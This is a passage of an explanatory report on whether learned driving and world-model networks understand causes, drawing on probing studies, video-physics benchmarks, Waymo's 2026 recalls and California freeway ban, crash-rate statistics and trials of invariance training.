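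Making legal next moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the state of the board, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

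They therefore added a test they call compression, on which a perfect score is 1. If two different routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones after either route.

They also tested detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move that kept the destination reachable, and the network had to continue from the taxi's new position. The last five columns give the percentage of routes that remained valid at each detour probability.

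| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy falls to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". The published test left every street open and instead pushed the taxi off the network's intended route.

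With a 1% chance of replacement per move and shortest routes averaging about 38 moves, roughly a third of trips would have included at least one replacement. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so almost any single detour seems to have been enough to ruin a route. A driver who has to take a side street because of roadworks must be able to continue from an unplanned position, an ability this network lacked. The driver must also notice the roadworks, which the test did not require.

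The network trained on random walks was far more robust. It had 31 times as many training routes as the one trained on shortest routes and was also much larger, so variety isn't the only possible explanation. But the network trained on traffic routes was as large as the random-walk network and had 11 times as many routes as the shortest-route network, yet it handled detours slightly worse than the shortest-route network did. Variety therefore probably mattered more than quantity. Random walks, unlike shortest routes, include wrong turns and the moves that follow them. DAgger helped the kart for much the same reason.

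Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. When they replaced 10% of a network's moves with other legal ones, only 5% of games stayed valid for a network trained on championship play, compared with 97% for one trained on random games. Expert behaviour can be a poor source of information about how the world works, because experts avoid many of the situations that could arise.

### A wrong map or a lost taxi

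Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They sampled 6,400 trips and added a false street only when a route would have been impossible without one. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then drew a second map from correct routes to which they had added random errors at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors came from an incoherent map rather than occasional random mistakes.

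Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection v they averaged the activations over training trips that had just reached it, then subtracted the average over all intersections:

uᵥ = average at v − overall average

Comparing the current activations with these averages identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited only the activations, so that they represented the taxi at a different intersection. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. When the taxi arrived at X, they subtracted 1.5 times the direction for X from the activations and added 1.5 times the direction for T. In 200 test cases, the network then chose the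 right move for T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

They repeated the edit with directions taken from a trained probe. The probe could read the taxi's position with 98% accuracy, but edits along its directions worked at most 59% of the time. So even when a network uses a variable, the direction a probe finds can be much better for reading that variable than for changing it.

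The network had also stored information about streets. A set of probes could use its activations and a move to predict the next intersection for 89% of legal moves, at intersections the researchers had excluded from the probes' training. A separate part of the activations encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

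Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to the network losing track of the taxi's location, rather than to a faulty map. The network represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of its activations, so the directions overlap. The signal for the current intersection became weak when the taxi had made many moves and was still far from its destination. This happened in about 0.1% of training positions but 5.4% of positions in the mapping test. Another intersection's signal could then dominate, and the network would choose a move that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location.

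The researchers checked this by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This is good evidence that the network's representation of position was part of the problem. But 28% of the detour trips still failed, so either there were other causes or the edit didn't fully correct that representation.

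The same distinction separates lacking a model of grip from misjudging the surface. The random-walk network's map was largely right, but the network applied it to the wrong place. Vafa and colleagues' check with random errors didn't rule this out, because a network that has lost track of its position makes systematic errors.

The reply does not extend to the networks that failed worst, for which Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still looks right. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues found that only 13% of intersections reached the 90% standard, and their probes predicted the next intersection for 24% of legal moves. The network did encode the direction of the destination. That information and an incomplete map were apparently enough to find shortest routes, but not to recover from a detour.

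Some of the random-walk network's weakness also came from stopping its training early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours at 75% of moves, an ordinary network produced valid routes 85% of the time. This rose to 95% when they added an objective that rewards the network for predicting its own next activations from its current ones and the next move, which is close to directly training it to form a world model. But training a network to predict eight moves ahead, without that objective, also gave 95%, so the gain on detours does not depend on the added objective.

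### Enough of a model for the training task

A network can also predict well from something much less general than the law that generated its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, including in systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as

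F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned to predict orbits by way of this law, a little extra training should have been enough.

The network's predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. For our own solar system, they were poor even after the network had trained on 1% of the true forces. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

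Part of this test may have been unfair. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion, much as a car's mass cancels out of its braking distance, so m₁ can be inferred from the path only through the sun's tiny movement. Jupiter displaces our sun by only about 0.005 of the Earth-sun distance, but the network received positions rounded to about 0.014 of that distance, so it may have had no good way to infer m₁. That would explain why the forces were the wrong size, but not why the law didn't include distance.

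Predicting an orbit does not require knowing the forces behind it. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that continues ellipses will predict orbits very well. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained an Othello network to output the whole board. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They wrote that the network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

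For a fixed task, a network seems to need only enough knowledge of the world to perform that task, but driving is less fixed than Othello. Suppose the drivers in the training data took a bend at 10 m/s both on packed snow and on dry asphalt with a poor view. A network that represented the two cases as the same would choose the right speed in both. If a dog then ran into the road, the car would need about 6 m to stop on the asphalt and 25 m on the snow, but the network could not tell which distance applied.

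The extra training is also a limited test, because it shows only whether a network readily applies what it has learned to a new question. The planet network might contain something useful that a few rounds of training on forces did not bring out, just as the taxi network had a good map that behavioural tests had missed. Editing the planet network's activations would be a better test of that.

### Physical laws outside the training range

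Video models matter more directly to driving, because developers want to use them as simulators for training driving policies. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models learn physics from video. They trained models of various sizes on up to 3 million simple videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell, then measured the balls' speeds in the videos the models generated.

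For a ball rolling at constant speed, a large model's average error was 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010 on true videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

The errors suggest that the models were copying the nearest training example. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames, as if the model had matched it to a fast ball going the other way. Colour also had more influence than speed or shape. For example, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball.

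The models did much better on cases that fell between their training examples than on cases outside that range. When the training speeds left out only a small range, a model usually predicted motion at the missing speeds correctly. In a more complicated world with eight kinds of object, Kang and colleagues trained models on some combinations of four objects and tested them on others. People judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. A model trained on many levels of grip and visibility might therefore handle a new combination of the two, but one trained only on dry roads would probably show a car stopping on ice as if it were on dry asphalt.

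More recent results are mixed. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six large video models to show an object hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement as numbers and as video, but their training included no explicit law of motion. A real pendulum takes about 7% longer per swing at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounted for under 1% of the squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six models reproduced it when first shown two seconds of a true swing.

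Four of those five models failed when given only a still picture of the object at 60°. One of them, Hunyuan, left the object hanging in the air, but made it swing correctly when given two seconds of motion. The model had therefore learned how a pendulum moves, but could not work out from one image that this one was about to fall. As with the taxi, a purely behavioural test could have led researchers to conclude that the model had not learned the law.

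The researchers also changed the shaking halfway through, by halving it, switching it to another pattern or stopping it. The best model followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately. Because the model was responding to interventions, this is much stronger evidence than a realistic video, but it covers only one kind of system, for which the models had trained on over 5,000 examples.

Without that sort of training, video models respond very weakly to the physical conditions they are given. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, asked ten models for videos of everyday collisions and slides, stating the gravity, friction and initial speed in the prompt. They then ran a physics simulator with many different values to find those that best matched each video. On videos with correct physics, this method recovered friction to within 1.4%. Even the lowest errors for the models' videos were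 more than ten times those for the correct videos. In one video meant to show the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s², objects fell as if it were 11.8 m/s².

The researchers also chose pairs of conditions on either side of a threshold, such as a book that slides fast enough to knock a can onto a shelf and one that doesn't. No model got both outcomes right in more than 42% of the pairs that could be scored. A driving simulator needs to predict such differences correctly, because a small change in grip can determine whether a car stops before it reaches a child.

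Fine-tuning on 72,000 simulated videos with varied conditions reduced the errors, even for types of interaction left out of the training. Giving the model the values as numbers as well as words reduced them further. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that 100 examples corrected the gravity in a model's videos and the correction carried over to new scenes, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. Combining laws remains harder. In *Apple-π* (2026), video models did worse when one event set up the next, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

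A driving simulator that a company trained on millions of hours of driving could be better than these models, which are not driving simulators. But ordinary driving recordings rarely include measurements of the friction between tyre and road (μ), and careful drivers seldom brake hard enough to reveal it. A video simulator trained on these recordings could show convincing snow but let cars brake as if the road were dry. A policy that practised in it would learn what snow looks like but not how it affects braking.

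### Irrelevant road users and stated reasons

In *CausalAgents* (2022), Waymo researchers applied the altered-world test to networks that forecast where vehicles will go. They edited recorded traffic scenes to remove road users that were irrelevant to the driver's behaviour, and the forecasts changed. If a parked car across the street has no influence on a driver, deleting it should not change the driver's predicted path.

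If deleting a road user who does not influence the driver changes the network's forecast, that is a warning sign, but it does not always mean that the network relied on a spurious cue. Cars waiting at a red light in the next lane, for example, do not cause the driver to stop, but when the network has no clear view of the light, they are good evidence that it is red. Deleting them removes that evidence, so a sensible forecaster would become less sure that the driver will stop. Whiteness, as evidence of snow, raises the same difficulty. The result is more worrying when the deleted road user provided no such evidence, or when the forecast also became less accurate. A full test would also delete relevant road users, since a network that ignored everyone would pass a test that deleted only irrelevant ones.

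Driving models that include a language model can generate reasons for their actions, but these reasons need testing like any other output of the network. If the reason given for braking is a pedestrian, testers can remove the pedestrian and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. If the car still brakes, the explanation was wrong. Testers can also replace the written reason with a different one before the model chooses its action. If the action stays the same, the text probably described the decision without influencing it.

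SimLingo's results in Fail2Drive show why both tests are needed. The model usually hit the people walking ahead of it, and its text falsely mentioned cars and cyclists. The text may have accurately reported an error inside the model. A cyclist moves several times faster than a pedestrian, so a network that had encoded the walkers as cyclists would predict that the gap would close slowly and would brake too late. Or the text may have had nothing to do with the driving. Editing the activations from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" and checking whether the car brakes earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

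## The record of driverless cars in roadworks, snow and poor visibility

Outsiders cannot edit the activations of Waymo's networks or rerun one of its drives with a single sign removed, so they have to judge driverless cars mainly by what they do on public roads. Recall reports are some of the most useful evidence. Manufacturers in the United States must send them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may go. Waymo filed at least four in 2026: two over roadworks, one over a flooded road, and one over a police officer who was briefly hidden from a car.

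### Entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into freeway roadworks, and five more did the same on April 19. The cars did not recognise the signs, according to Waymo's account of these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars notice and respond to closures.

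On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way and drove between the cones that closed the lane next to them. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it neared a point where several lanes merged.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It described the defect as vehicles entering roadworks and driving through them at speed because the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

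In the version of the report that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements but did not describe them in detail. In an amended version of July 2, it reported that all the cars had new software by June 29 and that it had started returning to freeways on June 25. The update improved the cars' recognition of roadworks, gave roadworks more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside them. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in roadworks. Outside the driving software, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

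Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have started investigating after the first entry on April 11. The earliest committee meeting in Waymo's report was on April 20, after five more entries. Less formal work may have begun sooner, but the report doesn't mention any. Koopman also points out that Waymo had already tried quick fixes for flooded roads and for stopped school buses, and that more incidents and a recall followed each time.

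### California's ban and the second recall

The same thing happened with roadworks. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and video shows an officer swerving in front of it.

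Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (new recall report, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

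By November 17, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Its cars kept running normally on city streets, and it continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On November 19 it filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. As of November 30, Waymo had no final fix and was dealing with the defect by keeping the cars off freeways.

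That makes 24 reported entries, 13 before the first recall and 11 before the second. If the eight autumn incidents include the three cars near Burlingame, as seems likely, then 18 of the 24 were clustered on just four dates. Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, but their habits vary. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that misleads one car will probably mislead the next car to reach it. The 24 entries may therefore come from only a few confusing layouts. This also strengthens Koopman's argument, because the first entry was a warning that any other car in the fleet could make the same mistake.

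It is hard to judge whether the June update helped. It may have fixed the layouts that caused trouble in spring but not others. Measuring any improvement would require the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly before and after the update, which a count of failures does not include.

### Perception, priorities or maps

The "and/or" in Waymo's description of the defect matters for the causal question. Suppose a car enters a coned-off lane whenever

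p × C < H

where p is the probability it assigns to the lane being closed, C is the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and H is the expected penalty for the alternative, such as merging close to a lorry. Let H be 12. A car with p = 0.2 and C = 50 enters the lane, because 10 is less than 12. A car with p = 0.9 and C = 10 also enters, because 9 is less than 12. The first car failed to recognise the closure. The second recognised it and gave it too little weight, but a worker standing in the lane would see the same thing in both cases.

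Testers could tell the two apart by making the closure more obvious. If a large sign raised p to 0.95 for both cars, the first would stay out, because 47.5 is more than 12, but the second would still go in. Waymo can presumably run such tests in simulation, or read p from its logs. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both versions of its June report.

A third possibility is that the cars that drove between cones treated each cone as an object to avoid hitting but didn't treat the row as a barrier. Waymo hasn't said whether this happened. It would resemble the failures in the simulated roadworks, where drivers responded more to familiar objects than to whether a lane was open. But Waymo's description of the defect fits a badly weighted choice between hazards just as well, and a car could make that mistake even with a good model of what cones mean.

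Maps also make the record harder to interpret. Waymo calls the Phoenix roadworks "pre-planned", so the cars could have stayed out without reading any signs if their maps had included the closures. Each Phoenix entry therefore involved two failures, one in the advance information and one on the road. Similarly, a car that avoids a closed ramp may do so only because the closure is on its map, so its success is not evidence that it can recognise an unannounced closure. Remote staff can also get a car out of trouble, which makes the whole system safer but hides what the car would have done by itself.

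The June remedy changed perception, priorities, speed, the handling of planned closures and remote help within a few weeks. That is sensible if the aim is to keep cars away from construction workers, but so many simultaneous changes make it uninformative as an experiment. The November report seems to be no more specific. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he credits to the DMV but links to the federal report. That wording covers both what the cars perceived and how they responded.

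### An officer who went out of view

Waymo's other November recall more closely resembles the tests of occlusion. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

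An officer's signal to stop normally remains in force when a lorry passes between the officer and the driver. A driverless car can get this wrong in two ways. It may keep no record of the officer once the lorry hides them, and so follow the traffic light as it would at an ordinary intersection. Or it may correctly predict that the officer is still standing behind the lorry, but misapply the convention and treat the signal as lasting only while the officer is visible.

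Testers could adapt the test with the child and the van by having an officer signal the car to stop shortly before a lorry blocks the car's view of the officer. They could then lengthen the blockage to find out how long the car keeps obeying the signal. No duration is obviously correct, because the officer may have walked away behind the lorry, and a car that waited for ever would be stuck, like the cloned policies that never moved off again.

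The collision shows that the hidden-person problem occurs on real roads as well as in simulators, and that a car can fail in this way even if it correctly perceived the person a moment before. A single case is little evidence of how often this happens.

### Children hidden by vehicles

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating. Waymo said at the time that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

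That estimate mainly concerns how fast the car reacted once the child was visible. One of NHTSA's questions was whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, on a street near a school at drop-off time, and the stopping rule makes clear why this matters. Braking at a given rate over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, so with speeds in mph,

17² − 6² = 253

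and √253 is about 15.9. If the car had started braking at the same point and with the same force, but from just under 16 mph, it would have stopped in time. A difference of little more than 1 mph before the child appeared would have been enough.

Reduced grip would have made an even bigger difference. With a quarter of the grip, braking over the same distance would have reduced the square of the speed in mph by only about 63, and the car would have hit the child at about 15 mph. The car's speed was nearly low enough for it to stop in time in Santa Monica, but would have been far too high on packed snow in Denver.

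Waymo has also had trouble with stopped school buses. Drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights even if they see nobody, because children may be about to cross, perhaps from behind the bus. In November, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier software update had failed to prevent Waymo's cars from passing such buses. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. School buses are common and brightly painted, so it seems unlikely that the cars passed them because they looked unfamiliar.

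### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, which it sells as Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras and requires a human to supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

Detecting reduced visibility is a separate task from detecting objects. In fog, a network may find no cars or people in the image either because the road is empty or because the fog hides them. A policy that responds only to detected objects would treat both cases as a clear road.

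A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a dry road needs about 52 m to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 s. If fog limits visibility to 30 m and the car doesn't slow down, it cannot stop before reaching a stationary obstacle, even if its cameras detect the obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

Tesla's crashes are harder to interpret than Waymo's because a person was supposed to be watching the road. A crash in fog involves a failure by the driver as well as the software, and the driver may have prevented other crashes by taking over in time. Glare also affects the driver's eyes and the cameras at the same time, so the driver is least able to help when help is most needed. Waymo's cars also carry radar and laser scanners, whose weaknesses differ from a camera's, so findings about Tesla's system don't apply directly to them.

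### Floods and snow

Waymo's flood recall is unusual because the report distinguishes what a car detected from what it did. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove in at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

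Slowing down is the right response to a wet road, but not to water deep enough to make the car lose control. The formula for stopping distance doesn't account for that danger. A model with a variable for grip but none for depth would recommend a lower speed in deep water, however accurately it estimated grip. This may or may not be why the car kept going. Waymo's report identifies the wrong response but not whether a learned network or a hand-written rule produced it. The first remedy used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from roads at risk of flooding, so it didn't require a car to assess the water.

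Waymo's programme for snow also depends on matching a response to a surface. Its cars classify the surface and slow down when traction is low. In an October 2025 post, Waymo reported "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snow, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It was expanding in Denver, Detroit and Washington, and planned to decide when to run cars there based on local conditions. It also lets cars lose traction on ice at closed test tracks, and simulates rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

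Waymo writes that its system uses what it "feels" as well as what it sees, which suggests that it judges grip partly from the car's own motion. Each car also shares what it learns about conditions with the rest of the fleet in its city, so a car that slides at a junction could warn the next one before it arrives. Waymo does not explain how it estimates traction or how quickly the information reaches other cars.

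The mileage is too small to show how safe the cars are in snow. Suppose they drove 50,000 snowy miles, and that human drivers in similar snow have one injury crash every 200,000 miles. A driver exactly as safe as the humans would have a 78% chance of having no injury crash over that distance, and one three times as dangerous would still have a 47% chance, so a crash-free record could not show which kind of driver the car was. The post also doesn't give the number of driverless miles, and on the other miles a specialist at the wheel might have prevented a crash. Tens of thousands of miles are much more useful for training and finding faults than for measuring safety.

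By early December the winter of 2026–27 had barely started, so there were no results from a full season.

### A good average and bad rare cases

Waymo's cars are nevertheless involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, by the company's own analysis. It covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Potter gives the company's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer. These numbers are compatible with everything above, because an average weights each condition by how often it occurs. If sᵢ is the share of miles in condition i and rᵢ the crash rate there, then

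overall rate = Σᵢ sᵢrᵢ

In the following invented example, snow accounts for 1% of miles, and the human injury-crash rate on ordinary roads is 1.

| | Share of miles | Human rate | Driverless rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Snow | 1% | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| All miles | 100% | 1.01 | 0.18 |

The driverless cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but 71% more in snow. If they never crashed on ordinary roads, their rate in snow could be about ten times the human rate without changing the overall figure. If a fleet never drives in snow, its average contains no information about how safely it would drive there.

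The human rate of 1.75 in the example is realistic. Qiu and Nixon (2008) pooled decades of research on weather and crashes and found that snow raises the crash rate by 84% and the injury rate by 75%. Roadworks seem to have a smaller effect. Khattak and colleagues (2002) studied 36 sites on Californian freeways and found that the rate of injury crashes was about 17% higher during the work than before it. Because human drivers also crash more in these conditions, a driverless car that gets worse in them may still be at least as safe as a human. In the example, the car's rate in snow would have to rise almost twelvefold, from 0.15 to 1.75, to match the human rate.

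Avoiding bad weather can explain very little of Waymo's low average crash rate. Suppose human drivers spent 5% of their miles in snow and the driverless cars spent none. The humans' average crash rate would rise from 1 to about 1.04, which would overstate the cars' advantage by less than one percentage point. Choosing easy streets could matter more, so the comparison has to use human drivers on similar roads.

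The closed-lane entries hardly affect the average for a different reason. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn cases, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes, and all of them happened after the period that the 82% covers. The entries could still have been dangerous, because no collisions in 11 entries is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. The true upper limit is probably higher, because entries on the same night are not independent.

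To compare Waymo directly with human drivers, we would need to know how many closed lanes each enters per thousand passed. Waymo's rate would also help the DMV decide when to lift its ban. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 without entering any. Those closures would need to vary in layout, since 3,000 trips past the same row of cones would mostly show that the cars can handle that row.

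## Trials of ways to make learned drivers more robust

Waymo changed several things at once in response to the closed-lane entries. Trials on research models are easier to learn from because researchers can train the same network with and without a single remedy. The trials most relevant to the causal question also keep some condition, such as snow, out of training. If a driver improves on snow after training on it, the added experience could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't show whether the driver learned anything about causes.

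### Training for invariance

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to learn causal structure from ordinary recordings. Their method, IRM, assumes that a cause has the same relation to the outcome in every environment, while a spurious cue's relation to it tends to vary. Developers therefore keep recordings from different environments separate instead of pooling them.

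Let Φ be the part of a network that turns an input into features, w the final step that turns features into an output, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. IRM minimises the total loss, Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), on the condition that the same w is the best final step in every environment. This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

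The derivative is zero if rescaling the output for that environment alone would not reduce the loss. Otherwise, λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a network is trained to estimate the chance that a white road is slippery by minimising squared error. In the mountains 90% of white roads are slippery, and on the coast 60% are. With equal amounts of data from each region, ordinary training gives an estimate of 75%. The derivatives are then −0.225 in the mountains and +0.225 on the coast, so they cancel when added. IRM squares them before adding, so using whiteness adds a penalty of about 0.10λ. If sliding under light braking indicates a slippery road 95% of the time in both regions, using that cue adds no penalty.

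Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs varied training data, because it cannot penalise a relation that never varies in that data. Before the car met its first snowy bend, every white road in its training had gripped well, so IRM would have kept white as a sign of safety.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. A digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. Its colour predicted the label 80 or 90% of the time in the training environments but only 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and labelled 17.1% of the test images correctly, while a model trained with IRM labelled 66.9% correctly.

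This advantage largely disappeared in broader tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, introduced DomainBed, a shared test made up of seven datasets. In one dataset, a network trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classifies sketches. Well-tuned ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy across the datasets, and IRM averaged 65.4%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

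Even on DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, IRM scored 52.0% against 51.5% for ordinary training when the researchers chose settings such as λ using images like those in training. IRM scored 67.7% against 57.8% when they chose the settings using images from the test environment, but a developer with no recordings of snow could not tune a driving model for snow this way.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) explains part of the difficulty with IRM. Even in a simple linear setting, the method needs more training environments than there are independent spurious cues, and a camera image could contain a great many. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that models using every available variable did better in new settings than models restricted to likely causes. Its 16 tasks used tables of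 data about people, such as their health or employment.

That result makes sense if non-causal cues often remain informative. A road's whiteness doesn't reduce grip, but a driver who ignored it would lose useful evidence of snow. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many standard benchmarks test invariance poorly because their spurious cues seldom become misleading in the test. None of these studies involved driving. Together they are fairly strong evidence against relying on current invariance methods, but much weaker evidence that causal structure wouldn't help a learned driver that had it.

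### Recordings of roadworks

The simplest alternative is to give a driver more examples of what it finds difficult. For *ROADWork Dataset* (2024), Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues annotated more than 5,000 work zones in 18 American cities. They then trained two versions of a network to predict a car's path, both using recorded paths through work zones. Only one version had also learned to pick out objects such as barriers, drums and temporary signs. That version's predicted paths were within half a degree of the true ones 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the other. Half a degree is about 26 cm to the side at a distance of 30 m.

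The comparison shows that recognising roadworks objects helps even when a network has been trained on paths through roadworks. Both versions of the network still had trouble where there was least road to follow, and Ghosh and colleagues report failures in heavily blocked work zones.

They also tested object detection. A detector trained on labelled images from only one city did worse in other cities than one trained on labelled images from every city, even after an adaptation method had used unlabelled images of the new cities. On a standard detection score out of 100, the gap was 5.4 points for cones and 20.7 for vertical panels, whose appearance varies more from city to city.

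*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) kept whole towns out of training. Its network, BF++, learned from roadworks in two simulated towns and had to predict lane edges, work zone edges and the path to drive. A prediction counted as correct if it was on average within 0.5 m of the true line. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of true lines the network found.

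| Predicted line | Towns used in training | Four other towns |
|---|---|---|
| Lane edges | 0.972 | 0.515 |
| Work-zone edges | 0.715 | 0.174 |
| Path to drive | 0.967 | 0.400 |

The network was trained on more than 130,000 images, and it seemed to have nearly solved path finding on familiar streets. Adding a laser scanner made almost no difference in the new towns. The training images showed cones and barriers in many kinds of light and rain, but only on roads in two towns.

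BF++ did better in closed-loop tests, with driving scores of 63.0 using a camera and 64.4 using a camera and laser scanner, compared with 59.3 for SimLingo on the same routes. However, some of the routes were in towns where BF++ had trained, and a hand-written rule limited the car's speed. A separate laser scanner measured the clear distance ahead, and the rule kept the car slow enough to stop with 3 m to spare when braking at 2 m/s².

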